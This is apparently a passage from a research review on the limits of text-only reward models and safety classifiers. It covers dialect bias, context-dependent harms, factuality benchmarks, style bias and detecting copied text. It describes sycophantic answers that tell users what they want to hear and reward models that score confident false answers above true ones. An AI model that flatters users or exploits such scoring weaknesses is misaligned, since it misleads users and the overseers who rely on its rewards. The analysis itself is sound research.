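Careful reasoning seems to add little on such tests. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained classifiers on the same data with and without written reasoning and found that the reasoning did not improve accuracy. A model with only 395 million parameters averaged 82.9%. One would expect this if most of these harms are plain from the wording, although Na suggests that the benchmarks may just be too easy for reasoning to help.

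Unfamiliar text is a bigger problem. When Zhang and colleagues prompted one model to detect toxicity, spam and negative sentiment together, F1 fell from 88.7% on benchmarks to 79.5% on posts from the social network Mastodon. Using labelled Mastodon posts as the examples in the prompt, with reasons for the labels, raised F1 to 87.5%. The classifier recovered most of the loss by learning how people write on Mastodon, without any facts about the posters.

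### Who is speaking and who is listening

A reply with harmless wording can still be harmful because of what it ignores in the user's message. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) describes a child who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. A reply that covers only volcanoes ignores a child in danger. A text-only reward model receives the child's message, but it has to be trained to use it. Egal and Taskin audited 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks and found none for a user's disclosure of harm by another person. They also sent five scripted disclosures to six consumer chatbots, and none of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that child interviewers recommend.

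Other cases depend on facts about the user that the conversation may not contain. Erotica is recognizable from the answer alone, but its suitability depends on the user's age. "A variable is a name for a stored value" is helpful to a beginner and condescending to a professional programmer. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), a benchmark for moderation agents, includes a Reddit case in which an ordinary request for advice becomes harmful once seven weeks of the user's comments reveal a bankruptcy.

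Whether a reclaimed slur is an insult also depends on the speaker. Members of a group may use the word among themselves in a friendly way, but it is an insult from an outsider. A chatbot belongs to no such group, so a reward model needs no further information about the speaker to judge the chatbot's own remarks. The user's identity can matter, however, when the chatbot edits or continues the user's writing. If a user asks for lighter punctuation in a memoir that contains a slur, whether repeating the word is respectful can depend on who the user is, and the reward model has that information only if the user has mentioned it.

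### Dialect mistaken for toxicity

A classifier can also be wrong when the text contains all the information required to judge it correctly. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, on African American English, a variety with its own regular grammar and pronunciation. On average, the model scored African American English 1.8 times higher than standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate".

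Reward models make related errors on African American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated the prompts and both answers in 1,843 RewardBench comparisons into the dialect, using fixed rules that its speakers had checked in earlier work. The meaning should stay the same, so a reward model should still prefer the same answer. All 17 reward models did worse on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model preferred a refusal, but when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model preferred an answer that supplied a PIN.

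Mire and colleagues then compared the scores of the same answer in standard English and African American English. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations of the score difference. Clumsy translation may partly explain this, since dialect speakers had rated the naturalness of one of the two translation tools' output at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models significantly preferred standard English and nine preferred African American English. Those pairs were mostly social media posts without a prompt, unlike the text that reward models usually score, so neither test establishes how large the bias is.

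It is unclear whether the effect is smaller in newer models. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models, some built on the newer Qwen3, by writing each reasoning problem in both standard English and African American English and attaching the same correct answer. Eight of the ten gave the two versions significantly different scores. The differences were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations for any type of task. Scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning.

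These differences are smaller than those Mire and colleagues found, but Yang changed the dialect of the question, while Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answer. When a training method compares answers to the same question, raising or lowering all their scores equally has little effect, but a preference for one dialect over another in the answers does affect training. The smaller differences are therefore weak evidence of progress.

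The underlying language models are still biased against speakers of African American English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that all ten language models it tested linked them with more negative adjectives as possible roommates, and nine did as neighbours. None linked speakers of standard English with more negative adjectives in either case.

### Missing facts and disputed standards

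People may disagree about whether an answer is insulting because they lack a fact, such as the user's age, or because they hold different standards. We can separate these cases by adding a standard $s$ to the earlier function, so that $h_s(x, y, w)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful by that standard. Evidence can settle $w$, the state of the world, but two people who know every relevant fact may still hold different standards $s$ and disagree about whether a joke is cruel.

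Suppose all the annotators know the full context of a joke, and 40% of them would call it insulting. A classifier that predicts a random annotator's label for the joke will be wrong at least 40% of the time, and access to a search engine or logs would not lower that error rate. A reward model trained on everyone's labels may give the joke a middling score that matches nobody's opinion.

Ferrao and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement on prompts that an earlier classifier had found difficult. Their annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator marked half the prompts as harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean they agreed on about 78% of them. Annotators would probably disagree less on ordinary prompts. They also had to guess each user's intent from the prompt alone, so some of the disagreement comes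 from missing information.

The Qwen developers report that they trained a strict and a lenient version of their classifier by changing the mix of safe and unsafe training examples, then labelled texts "controversial" when the two versions disagreed. The finished classifier has a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The table gives the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of user prompts.

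| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

Both columns use the same classifier and prompts. The scores differ because one mode matches the benchmark labellers' standard better than the other. The report's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark, but a developer could choose that mode only by knowing in advance which standard applied.

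Other comparisons give similar results. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 93.9% on Meta's internal test of English answers, but averages 70.7% on the answer benchmarks in the Qwen report. Meta warns that each classifier should do best on data that follows its own policy. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of safety filters, found that Llama Guard's verdicts had a kappa of only 0.34 with another moderation model's and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard's.

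Communities also set their own norms. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Wall Street Bets, a Reddit forum whose members willingly describe themselves with ableist terms. Perspective, Google's toxicity service, defines a toxic comment partly as one "likely to make people leave a discussion". By that definition, the same comment could be toxic on one forum and not on another. Even when the forum is known, a developer still has to decide whether its norms should count.

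The practical remedy is to give the model a written standard. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows developers how to put their own category descriptions in the classifier's prompt. Zhang and colleagues let individual users block or unblock a type of content by adding as little as one example or definition. A reward model could receive a standard in the same way, as part of the conversation.

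Whether a chatbot should answer in the user's dialect depends on what users want, and even the people most affected disagree. Mire and colleagues found that when a question is in African American English, reward models prefer answers in standard English, a preference the researchers regard as harmful. But they also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

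### Harms that no single answer reveals

Some flattery is visible in a single conversation. If a user pastes in a clumsy poem and the policy calls it a masterpiece, the reward model can compare the praise with the poem. Flattery that follows the user's opinions is harder to detect. Suppose a supporter of rent control asks whether it works, and the policy replies that the evidence is mostly favourable. The reply is polite and perhaps defensible. If the policy tells an opponent that the evidence is mostly unfavourable, it is telling people what they want to hear. The reward model can't establish this from either conversation alone, because a policy that gives everyone the same answer could have written either reply.

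Unequal treatment of groups also fits the definition of a fact-dependent harm. A curt reply to a user named Jamal may be an accident or part of a pattern, and the text is the same either way. The missing fact is what the policy would have written to someone else. The developer can easily find this out by running the policy again, unlike private facts about a stranger's life.

Paired prompts do this systematically. The tester writes two prompts that differ in one feature, such as a name, a dialect or a stated opinion, and scores the answers to both. If $s(y)$ is the score for rudeness, praise or agreement with a fixed position, the average difference over $n$ pairs is

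$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(y_i^A) - s(y_i^B)\right].$$

Perez and colleagues compared groups in a similar way by putting different names into the same questions. The dialect studies apply this method to reward models themselves.

A single pair is weak evidence, because a policy's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose 6% of a policy's replies to one group are rude, compared with 3% of its replies to another. With 100 replies per group, the gap is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. With 2,000 per group, it is more than four standard errors. The scorer also has to be unbiased, since a classifier that wrongly scores a dialect as toxic will show a difference even if the policy's replies are equally polite to both groups.

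A developer who wants to train against unequal treatment has to score the answers together, for example by subtracting a penalty for the gap between them. A policy that insulted everyone equally would avoid that penalty, so each answer still needs its ordinary score. The developer also needs a standard for which differences are appropriate, since a user who mentions being vegetarian, for example, should get different recipes.

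### Categories that text-only moderation models cannot check

Many moderation models list insults and threats alongside harms that depend on facts outside the text. *ExpGuard* (2026), a moderation model for specialized fields, has categories for privacy violation, intellectual property infringement and harmful misinformation, but its prompt contains only the category names, the instructions and the conversation. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) lists defamation, personal privacy and commercial secrets. The table compares what text can show in such categories with the facts needed to decide whether the harm is present.

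| Category | Classifier | Visible in the text | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Llama Guard 3 | A damaging claim about a named person | Whether the claim is false |
| Elections | Llama Guard 3 | A statement about when or where to vote | The real time and place |
| Copyright violation | Qwen3Guard | A request for a novel's text, or a literary passage | Whether the passage is copied, and with whose permission |
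| Personal information | Qwen3Guard | A string in the form of an address or ID number | Whose it is, and whether they allowed its release |

Meta defines defamation as responses that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". The wording of "Councillor Hale took bribes from a builder" shows that the claim could injure a reputation, but not whether it is false.

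The classifier can still detect several things that often accompany the harm, including the user's request. Asking for a fake news report about Hale reveals the purpose, whatever Hale did. This signal is unreliable, though. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) describes a test of several moderation models on 669,280 prompts that asked for misinformation. Newer versions flagged more of the prompts than older ones, but a large portion still passed as safe, and many fitted none of the models' harm categories.

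A classifier may also flag a text because of its topic. Aegis, a moderation taxonomy from NVIDIA, covers content that "requests, mentions, or contains" personal information, so a text can fall into the category without exposing anyone. Safety filters for training data do not usually screen for such topics, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* found that, among sentences that none of the audited filters had flagged, 34.7% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts were for intellectual property and 33.9% were for privacy. A sentence seldom shows who owns it or whether its contents are secret, so most of these verdicts probably reflect the sentence's topic or form.

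The third is manner. Yin and colleagues' privacy scale puts an answer that discusses invasions of privacy at level 1, one that gives general instructions at level 2, detailed instructions at level 3 and ready-to-use instructions at level 4. A reader can apply the scale without looking anything up. It measures how much an answer would help someone invade another person's privacy, which is a real harm, but not whether the answer itself exposes anyone.

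The training labels often have the same limits. The Qwen developers labelled much of their data by a vote among their own language models, checked against a small set of human labels. If those models could not identify whether a passage came from a copyrighted novel, the classifier could not learn to do so from their labels.

Developers of moderation classifiers differ in how they treat categories such as misinformation and defamation. Egal and Taskin found no published definitions for WildGuard's categories of copyright violation and misinformation, so it is unclear what the classifier should detect. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation model for local use, maps other systems' categories onto its own but has no counterpart for misinformation. Meta includes defamation, intellectual property and elections but acknowledges that these categories may require factual, up-to-date knowledge. It recommends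 more complex systems where accuracy on them matters.

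## Falsehood judged without looking anything up

A text-only reward model can compare a factual claim with its stored knowledge, but the answer's style, such as its length or confidence, can also affect the score. A false answer can therefore score higher than a true one if it is better written.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for reward models, gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different quantum effect, made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score to 4.66, higher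 than the correct answer's score.

### Contradicting a document and being wrong about the world

If the user supplies a document, a reward model can compare the answer with it. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) call agreement with the supplied documents faithfulness and agreement with the facts correctness. An answer can have either without the other. For example, if a user pastes in a guide that wrongly says a bridge opened in 1931, then asks when it opened, an answer of 1931 is faithful but incorrect.

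| Year in the guide | Year in the answer | Real year | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 1931 | 1931 | Yes | Yes |
| 1931 | 1931 | 1934 | Yes | No |
| 1931 | 1934 | 1934 | No | Yes |
| 1931 | 1934 | 1931 | No | No |

The reward model receives only the first two columns. They are enough to work out whether the answer is faithful, but not whether it is correct, because the top two rows contain the same text in those columns, and so do the bottom two. Which property matters depends on the request. In a summary of the guide, 1934 is an error whatever the real year is, but a user ordering a plaque for the bridge needs the real year.

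An answer can also go beyond a document without contradicting it. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the question is when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document says the novel came out in 1949, and the answer says Orwell wrote it that year. A careful reader can see that the document does not support the answer, since writing a book and publishing it are different events. But authors sometimes do both in one year, so the text does not show that the answer is false. Ma and colleagues mark it wrong because Orwell wrote the book in 1948.

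Reward models often fail to detect such errors even when given supporting documents. Ma and colleagues collected 2,133 queries from a Tencent search engine, with supporting documents and about four answers to each. One annotator marked whether each sentence was faithful to the documents, and another, who could search the web, marked whether it was correct. About 12% of the sentences in the test set were incorrect. A 32-billion-parameter reward model trained only on the correctness labels had an F1 of 31.9% at finding them. The best version, which learned to judge faithfulness first and then reason about correctness, reached 34.5%. Flagging every sentence would score about 21.7%. The results do not separate errors that the documents could have revealed from those that only the web search could reveal, so it is unclear how much F1 would improve if the models used the documents better.

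### Picking the accurate answer out of four

The factuality section of *RewardBench 2* tests reward models mainly on errors about the world. Each item pairs a question that a real user asked a chatbot with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the accurate answer highest, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

The team collected answers from nine language models. Some were ordinary answers, and others came from models given a hidden instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the team used these labels to assemble the sets of four. Claude Sonnet 3.7 picked the most accurate answer in each set. The team discarded the sets on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total, and checked some of the rest by hand. The final section has 475 items.

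One item asks for the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. A rejected answer mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, which sounds wrong even to someone who knows little about the game. Another rejected answer gives each Test innings a 90-minute limit, which a reader would need some knowledge of cricket to recognize as false.

The table shows a selection of scores. The last four rows come from *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how written guidance affects LLM judges. The study used 100 items to develop the guidance and the rest for testing, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

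| Scorer | Type | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | LLM judge | 87.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8 billion | Reward model | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 82.7 |
| RewardBench 2 team's model, Llama, 70 billion | Reward model | 81.3 |
| RewardBench 2 team's model, Llama, 8 billion | Reward model | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with guidance (2026) | LLM judge | 84.4 |
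| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | LLM judge | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with guidance (2026) | LLM judge | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (2026) | LLM judge | 52.2 |

The top scorer reached 87.2 without looking anything up, but only on questions where GPT-4o and Claude agreed. Those two models supplied the labels, and the procedure that the team describes has no search step, so the labels have the same weakness as the models they test. If GPT-4o and Claude share a misconception, it is labelled as true. Discarding the 30% of questions on which they disagreed also removed many that strong language models find hard to judge. If the top scorer had done no better than chance on the discarded questions, its score on the full set would have been 0.7 × 87.2 + 0.3 × 25, or about 69. The true figure could be higher or lower, and some discarded sets may have had more than one acceptable answer.

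The benchmark's truth labels may also favour reward models trained on certain data. *RewardBench 2* reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75.4 on factuality when trained on the Tulu preference mix, but 62.5 when trained on an older Skywork collection. The Tulu collection is more than three times as large, which may explain the gap. However, GPT-4o supplied both the Tulu preferences and the benchmark's first round of truth labels, so the reward model may have learned GPT-4o's opinions along with some facts.

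The team tried building the section with only naturally occurring errors, with only induced errors, and with both. Natural errors were the hardest for reward models to spot. This makes sense because a model induced to write something false may produce an error that stands out, whereas an ordinary hallucination is text that a language model rated likely enough to write, and a reward model built on a similar language model may rate it just as likely. The final section mixes natural errors with a somewhat larger number of induced ones, since natural errors alone gave too few items. A policy in training normally makes only natural errors, so the published scores probably overstate how well these reward models would catch its mistakes.

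### When the false answer is better written

The chat section of *RM-Bench* has more reliable labels because people checked them. GPT-4o answered 519 questions about the world, then inserted an error into each answer, prompted with 23 worked examples. One example changes the number of cruciate ligaments in the human knee from two to three. Human annotators verified that the original answer was right and the altered one wrong. Only 183 pairs passed, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a later study of bias in reward models, reports 129 chat prompts. All of the errors were inserted deliberately, which probably makes them easier to spot than errors a model makes on its own.

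To separate knowledge from style, the researchers had GPT-4o write three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and bold type. They then compared each version of the correct answer with each version of the false one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the correct answer scored higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Scorer | False answer more detailed or formatted | Same style | Correct answer more detailed or formatted |
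|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 80.0 | 94.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 18.6 | 72.1 | 93.3 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 52.1 | 75.4 | 86.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 80.3 | 82.7 | 72.9 |

When the correct and false answers had the same style, the Skywork model scored the correct one higher four times out of five, so it had much of the necessary knowledge. When the false answer had more detail or formatting, the model scored it higher about two times in three, because the penalty for the error was usually smaller than the bonus for the style.

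Style bias varies between scorers. SOLAR, a chat model used as a scorer, was about as accurate when the false answer was more elaborate as when the styles matched, but less accurate when the correct answer was more elaborate. Larger scorers were not always more accurate. Nemotron has about 40 times as many parameters as the Skywork model but was less accurate when the styles matched.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but rewards designed for factuality still have related problems. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) took answers from language models trained with several factuality methods and scored all of them with each method's reward. The rewards disagreed with each other and with factuality benchmarks, and the paper concludes that they measure length, format or brevity instead of factuality. The reward from FLAME, the system that checks single facts to build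 training pairs, ranked the untrained model's answers above those of the model FLAME had trained. At least one of the other rewards retrieves Wikipedia pages, so adding a lookup does not automatically make a reward measure factuality.

### Assertive wording and human labels

Human labels are one likely source of these biases. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people notice fewer errors in confident answers. They had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions called for simple or complex language, and some answers were written without any of these instructions.

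The experiment produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table excludes refusals and gives the percentage of answers with a factual error and the percentage that misrepresented something in the user's request.

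| Wording | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, crowdworkers | Request misrepresented, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The researchers marked the most factual errors in assertive answers, while the crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. The crowdworkers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive answers. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

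The researchers estimated their rates from about 60 answers per instruction, and the people who checked those answers were also testing the hypothesis. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could therefore be partly due to chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to explain that way.

The crowdworkers' instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts. But Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two answers and checking both for several kinds of error. Few people could verify many facts in that time. The workers also missed most of the answers that misrepresented the request, which they could have found by comparing the answer with the prompt. Labels can therefore be poor even for errors that can be detected from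 the text alone.

Overall quality ratings rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). In an earlier experiment without the special instructions, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on ratings like these would learn to reward a confident tone and get only a weak signal about truth. The correlation does not prove that tone caused the higher ratings, because assertive answers may also have been more useful.

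### A reference that does not exist

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, lists hallucination among the problems that have persisted across generations. Its first example is made-up references, which are a particularly clear case of text that looks right but is wrong.

Suppose a user asks for research on preventing school dropout in rural areas, and the policy cites "Halvorsen and Iyer (2014), Bus routes and early school leaving in upland districts, *Journal of Rural Schooling* 12(3), 201–219". The citation is invented, but it has authors, a year, a journal and page numbers in the right order. The title fits the request, a link between bus routes and dropout is plausible, and the text doesn't contradict itself.

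The reward model's stored knowledge doesn't include this article, but it doesn't include many real articles on such a small topic either. Even the largest model that Smith and colleagues tested did much worse on references for this topic than for climate change. Failing to recognize a reference is therefore good evidence that a supposedly famous paper on climate change doesn't exist, but much weaker evidence that an obscure one on rural schools doesn't.

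If the policy supplies ten references, five real and five invented, and the reward model recognizes only two of the real ones, it can't tell the other three from the five invented ones. Each of those eight then has a five-eighths chance of being invented. Flagging all eight catches every invented reference but also flags three real papers, while accepting all eight lets all five invented references through. A search of a complete catalogue would classify all ten correctly.

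Catalogues have gaps, so a cited paper's absence is strong evidence, but not proof, that the citation was invented. A matching entry shows that the paper exists, but a checker has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

Software packages raise the same problem. Suppose the policy tells a user to install a Python package called "tidy-dates-csv", and no such package exists. The name describes a sensible function and follows normal conventions, so nothing in the text shows that the package doesn't exist. One query to the Python package registry would show whether the name is in use.

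The correct verdict can also change after the answer is written. Anyone can publish a package under an unused name, so a command that fails today might install malicious code next month. A reward model with fixed weights would give the command the same score on both dates. The registry would show that the package had appeared, but someone would have to inspect its code to learn whether it was safe.

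### Larger models and unused knowledge

Larger models judge facts better when other things are equal. The 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model from *RewardBench 2* scored 7 points higher on factuality than the 8-billion-parameter one trained on the same comparisons. But some scorers contain knowledge they don't use, and developers can get them to use more of it without adding any facts.

Yue and colleagues tested one way to do this, using written guidance. A language model studied 100 labelled items and wrote general instructions on how to compare answers and which qualities to put first. Adding these instructions to the judge's prompt for every remaining item raised the factuality score by about 10 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, 12 for the 8-billion one and 15 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judges' weights did not change, and general instructions are unlikely to contain the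 facts needed for new questions, so the judges must have been making poor use of the information they already had. Part of the gain may also come from learning what wrong answers look like in this benchmark, especially the induced ones.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) proposes another approach, INTRA, which scores one claim at a time using a language model's internal states. The model processes the claim and produces a state for each token at each layer. For every layer in the middle third of the model, INTRA takes a weighted average of the states, and a small classifier turns the average into a probability that the claim is true. A formula then combines the layers' probabilities into a single score.

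Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets, including one that groups facts by how often people view the relevant Wikipedia page. Methods that read internal states often did better than methods based on the probability of the claim's words, and INTRA had the best average. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest using such a score as a training reward. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that similar detectors performed near chance on RAGTruth. This is a reason for caution, although their test used answers based on supplied passages, while INTRA judges claims by themselves.

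*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also improve a model's recall of facts it already stores, without adding new knowledge. A model that had rarely produced the right answer learned to produce it reliably, because training reinforced the rare successes. The experiments tested models that answer questions, but a reward model built on one of them might also benefit.

This kind of training works only if the model sometimes finds the right answer by itself. Guidance and INTRA are similarly limited because neither can supply a fact that the weights lack.

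## Copying

A copied passage can be accurate, polite and well written, and its wording may not show that it came from somewhere else. Suppose a policy writes, "The harbour lights went out one by one, like guests leaving a party." Whether this sentence is original depends on which other texts exist. It would be a copy if it opened a novel from 2009, for example, but a text-only reward model would receive the same input whether or not that novel existed.

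A matching earlier text does not prove copying, because two writers can arrive at the same sentence independently. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a theoretical paper on copyright and generative models, explains that a copyright holder has to prove both substantial similarity and access, meaning the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the original. For a language model, the main evidence of access is the training corpus. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a model can memorize only its training data. If neither the original nor any quotation from it was in the corpus, even an exact match is a coincidence. The same test applies to leaks of training data. A sentence that matches a company's internal memo is a leak only if the memo was in the corpus.

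Copying from the conversation is different because it can be identified from the text alone. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) subtracted any overlap with the prompt when they measured how much web text chatbots reproduce.

### Matching exact words

The simplest detector looks up runs of consecutive words in a collection of earlier texts, as Perez and colleagues did with runs of 13. The designer has to choose the length, and short runs are useless because nearly all of them appear in earlier text. In *ParaPO*, a study of training against verbatim output, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write stories and searched for the stories' n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens) in the Pile, a large open corpus. The Pile contained 99.0% of the 5-grams but only 17.3%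 of the 11-grams. Human writing also overlaps with earlier text. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) found that at the median position in a human-written document, the six preceding tokens occurred together somewhere in a corpus of 360 billion tokens, from which they had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts.

Aerni and colleagues gave chatbots ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a film review. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for strings from the answers that were at least 50 characters long, or roughly nine words. Between 7% and 15% of each chatbot's text belonged to a matching string. Some were distinctive, such as "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Others were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

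Requiring a longer match removes most stock phrases but also misses short copies. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. No single length suits every kind of text, since a whole haiku can be shorter than 100 characters, while set-up code that thousands of programmers share can be much longer.

Comparisons with other writing help show how much of the overlap is coincidence. For short stories and simple explanations, the median human text had no 50-character match, while the median for some chatbots was as high as 7.5% of the text. News articles about events before a model's training cutoff overlapped with the web almost twice as much as articles about later events. Memorization therefore explains a good part of the overlap, but these averages don't show whether any particular match is a copy.

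Very high overlap is stronger evidence of copying. Aerni and colleagues checked 135 human film reviews in which at least 80% of the text matched the web, and 122 of them were copies of older reviews. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure in *Infini-gram mini* to find test questions that have leaked onto the web. They take the 50-character string that starts at each word and compute the share of these strings that occurs in the corpus. They call a text clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious if it is in between. A suspicious share is hard to interpret because one copied paragraph can produce the same number as scattered stock phrases.

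### Searching trillions of words

Reading an entire corpus for every answer would take too long, so developers build an index first. Infini-gram uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts the two endings that start with "an" next to each other, so the program can count how often "an" occurs by finding where that block starts and ends. It finds each edge by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 40 steps for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The index for a corpus of that size takes up 10 terabytes, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

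Xu and colleagues reduced the storage by compressing the text and the index together. Their index is 44% the size of the text, and they built one for 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine. The compression makes searches slower. Counting the occurrences of a string of up to 10 characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, but a string of 1,000 characters takes between 8 and 25 seconds, depending on the corpus.

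Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that traces the answers of OLMo, a family of open language models, to their full training data of 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest runs of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the runs least likely to occur by chance. The system multiplies together the frequencies of a run's tokens and keeps the runs with the lowest products, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
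3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. Merge runs that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by their relevance to the conversation.

The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. The second step removes many stock phrases, such as "at the end of the day", because they consist of very common words and so have a high product. It might also discard "To be, or not to be" for the same reason. Liu and colleagues found that this rule led to more relevant documents than keeping the longest runs did.

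OLMoTrace finds only verbatim matches, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as the cause of an answer. The tool also requires the model's complete training data, which most developers keep private. Aerni and colleagues had to substitute public web text up to March 2022, so their figures are a lower bound on how much the chatbots reproduced. An index of the web also lacks most books still in copyright. A long match is good evidence that an earlier text exists, but finding no match shows only that the text is not in that index.

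### Near copies and paraphrases

Changing a word every line or two defeats an exact search. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested this on computer code. They took fragments from known programs, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and had several systems search for the source among 100,000 programs. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

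| Fragment length in tokens | Exact search (OLMoTrace) | Fingerprints | Vectors, then fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

Exact search did best on the shortest fragments, which seldom contained a changed name. In longer fragments, the changed names broke the match into short pieces that many programs share. The comparison is slightly uneven because Gurioli and colleagues seem to have altered all the fragments for the exact search but only half for the other systems. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points, since the other systems' scores fell only gradually with more renaming.

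The fingerprint method, Winnowing, first strips out spaces and comments. It then turns every run of five characters into a number and keeps the smallest number in each group of four neighbouring runs. Two documents with eight matching characters in a row therefore share at least one number, and the method compares documents by the proportion of numbers they share. Changing a name removes only a few numbers. Because the search is slow on large collections, the combined system first uses a neural network to represent each program as a vector, then compares fingerprints only for the 100 programs with the closest vectors.

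Gurioli and colleagues left out code with added or deleted statements, and code that did the same job in a different way. Such code may come from one source or generalize over many, so it has no single right answer to score against.

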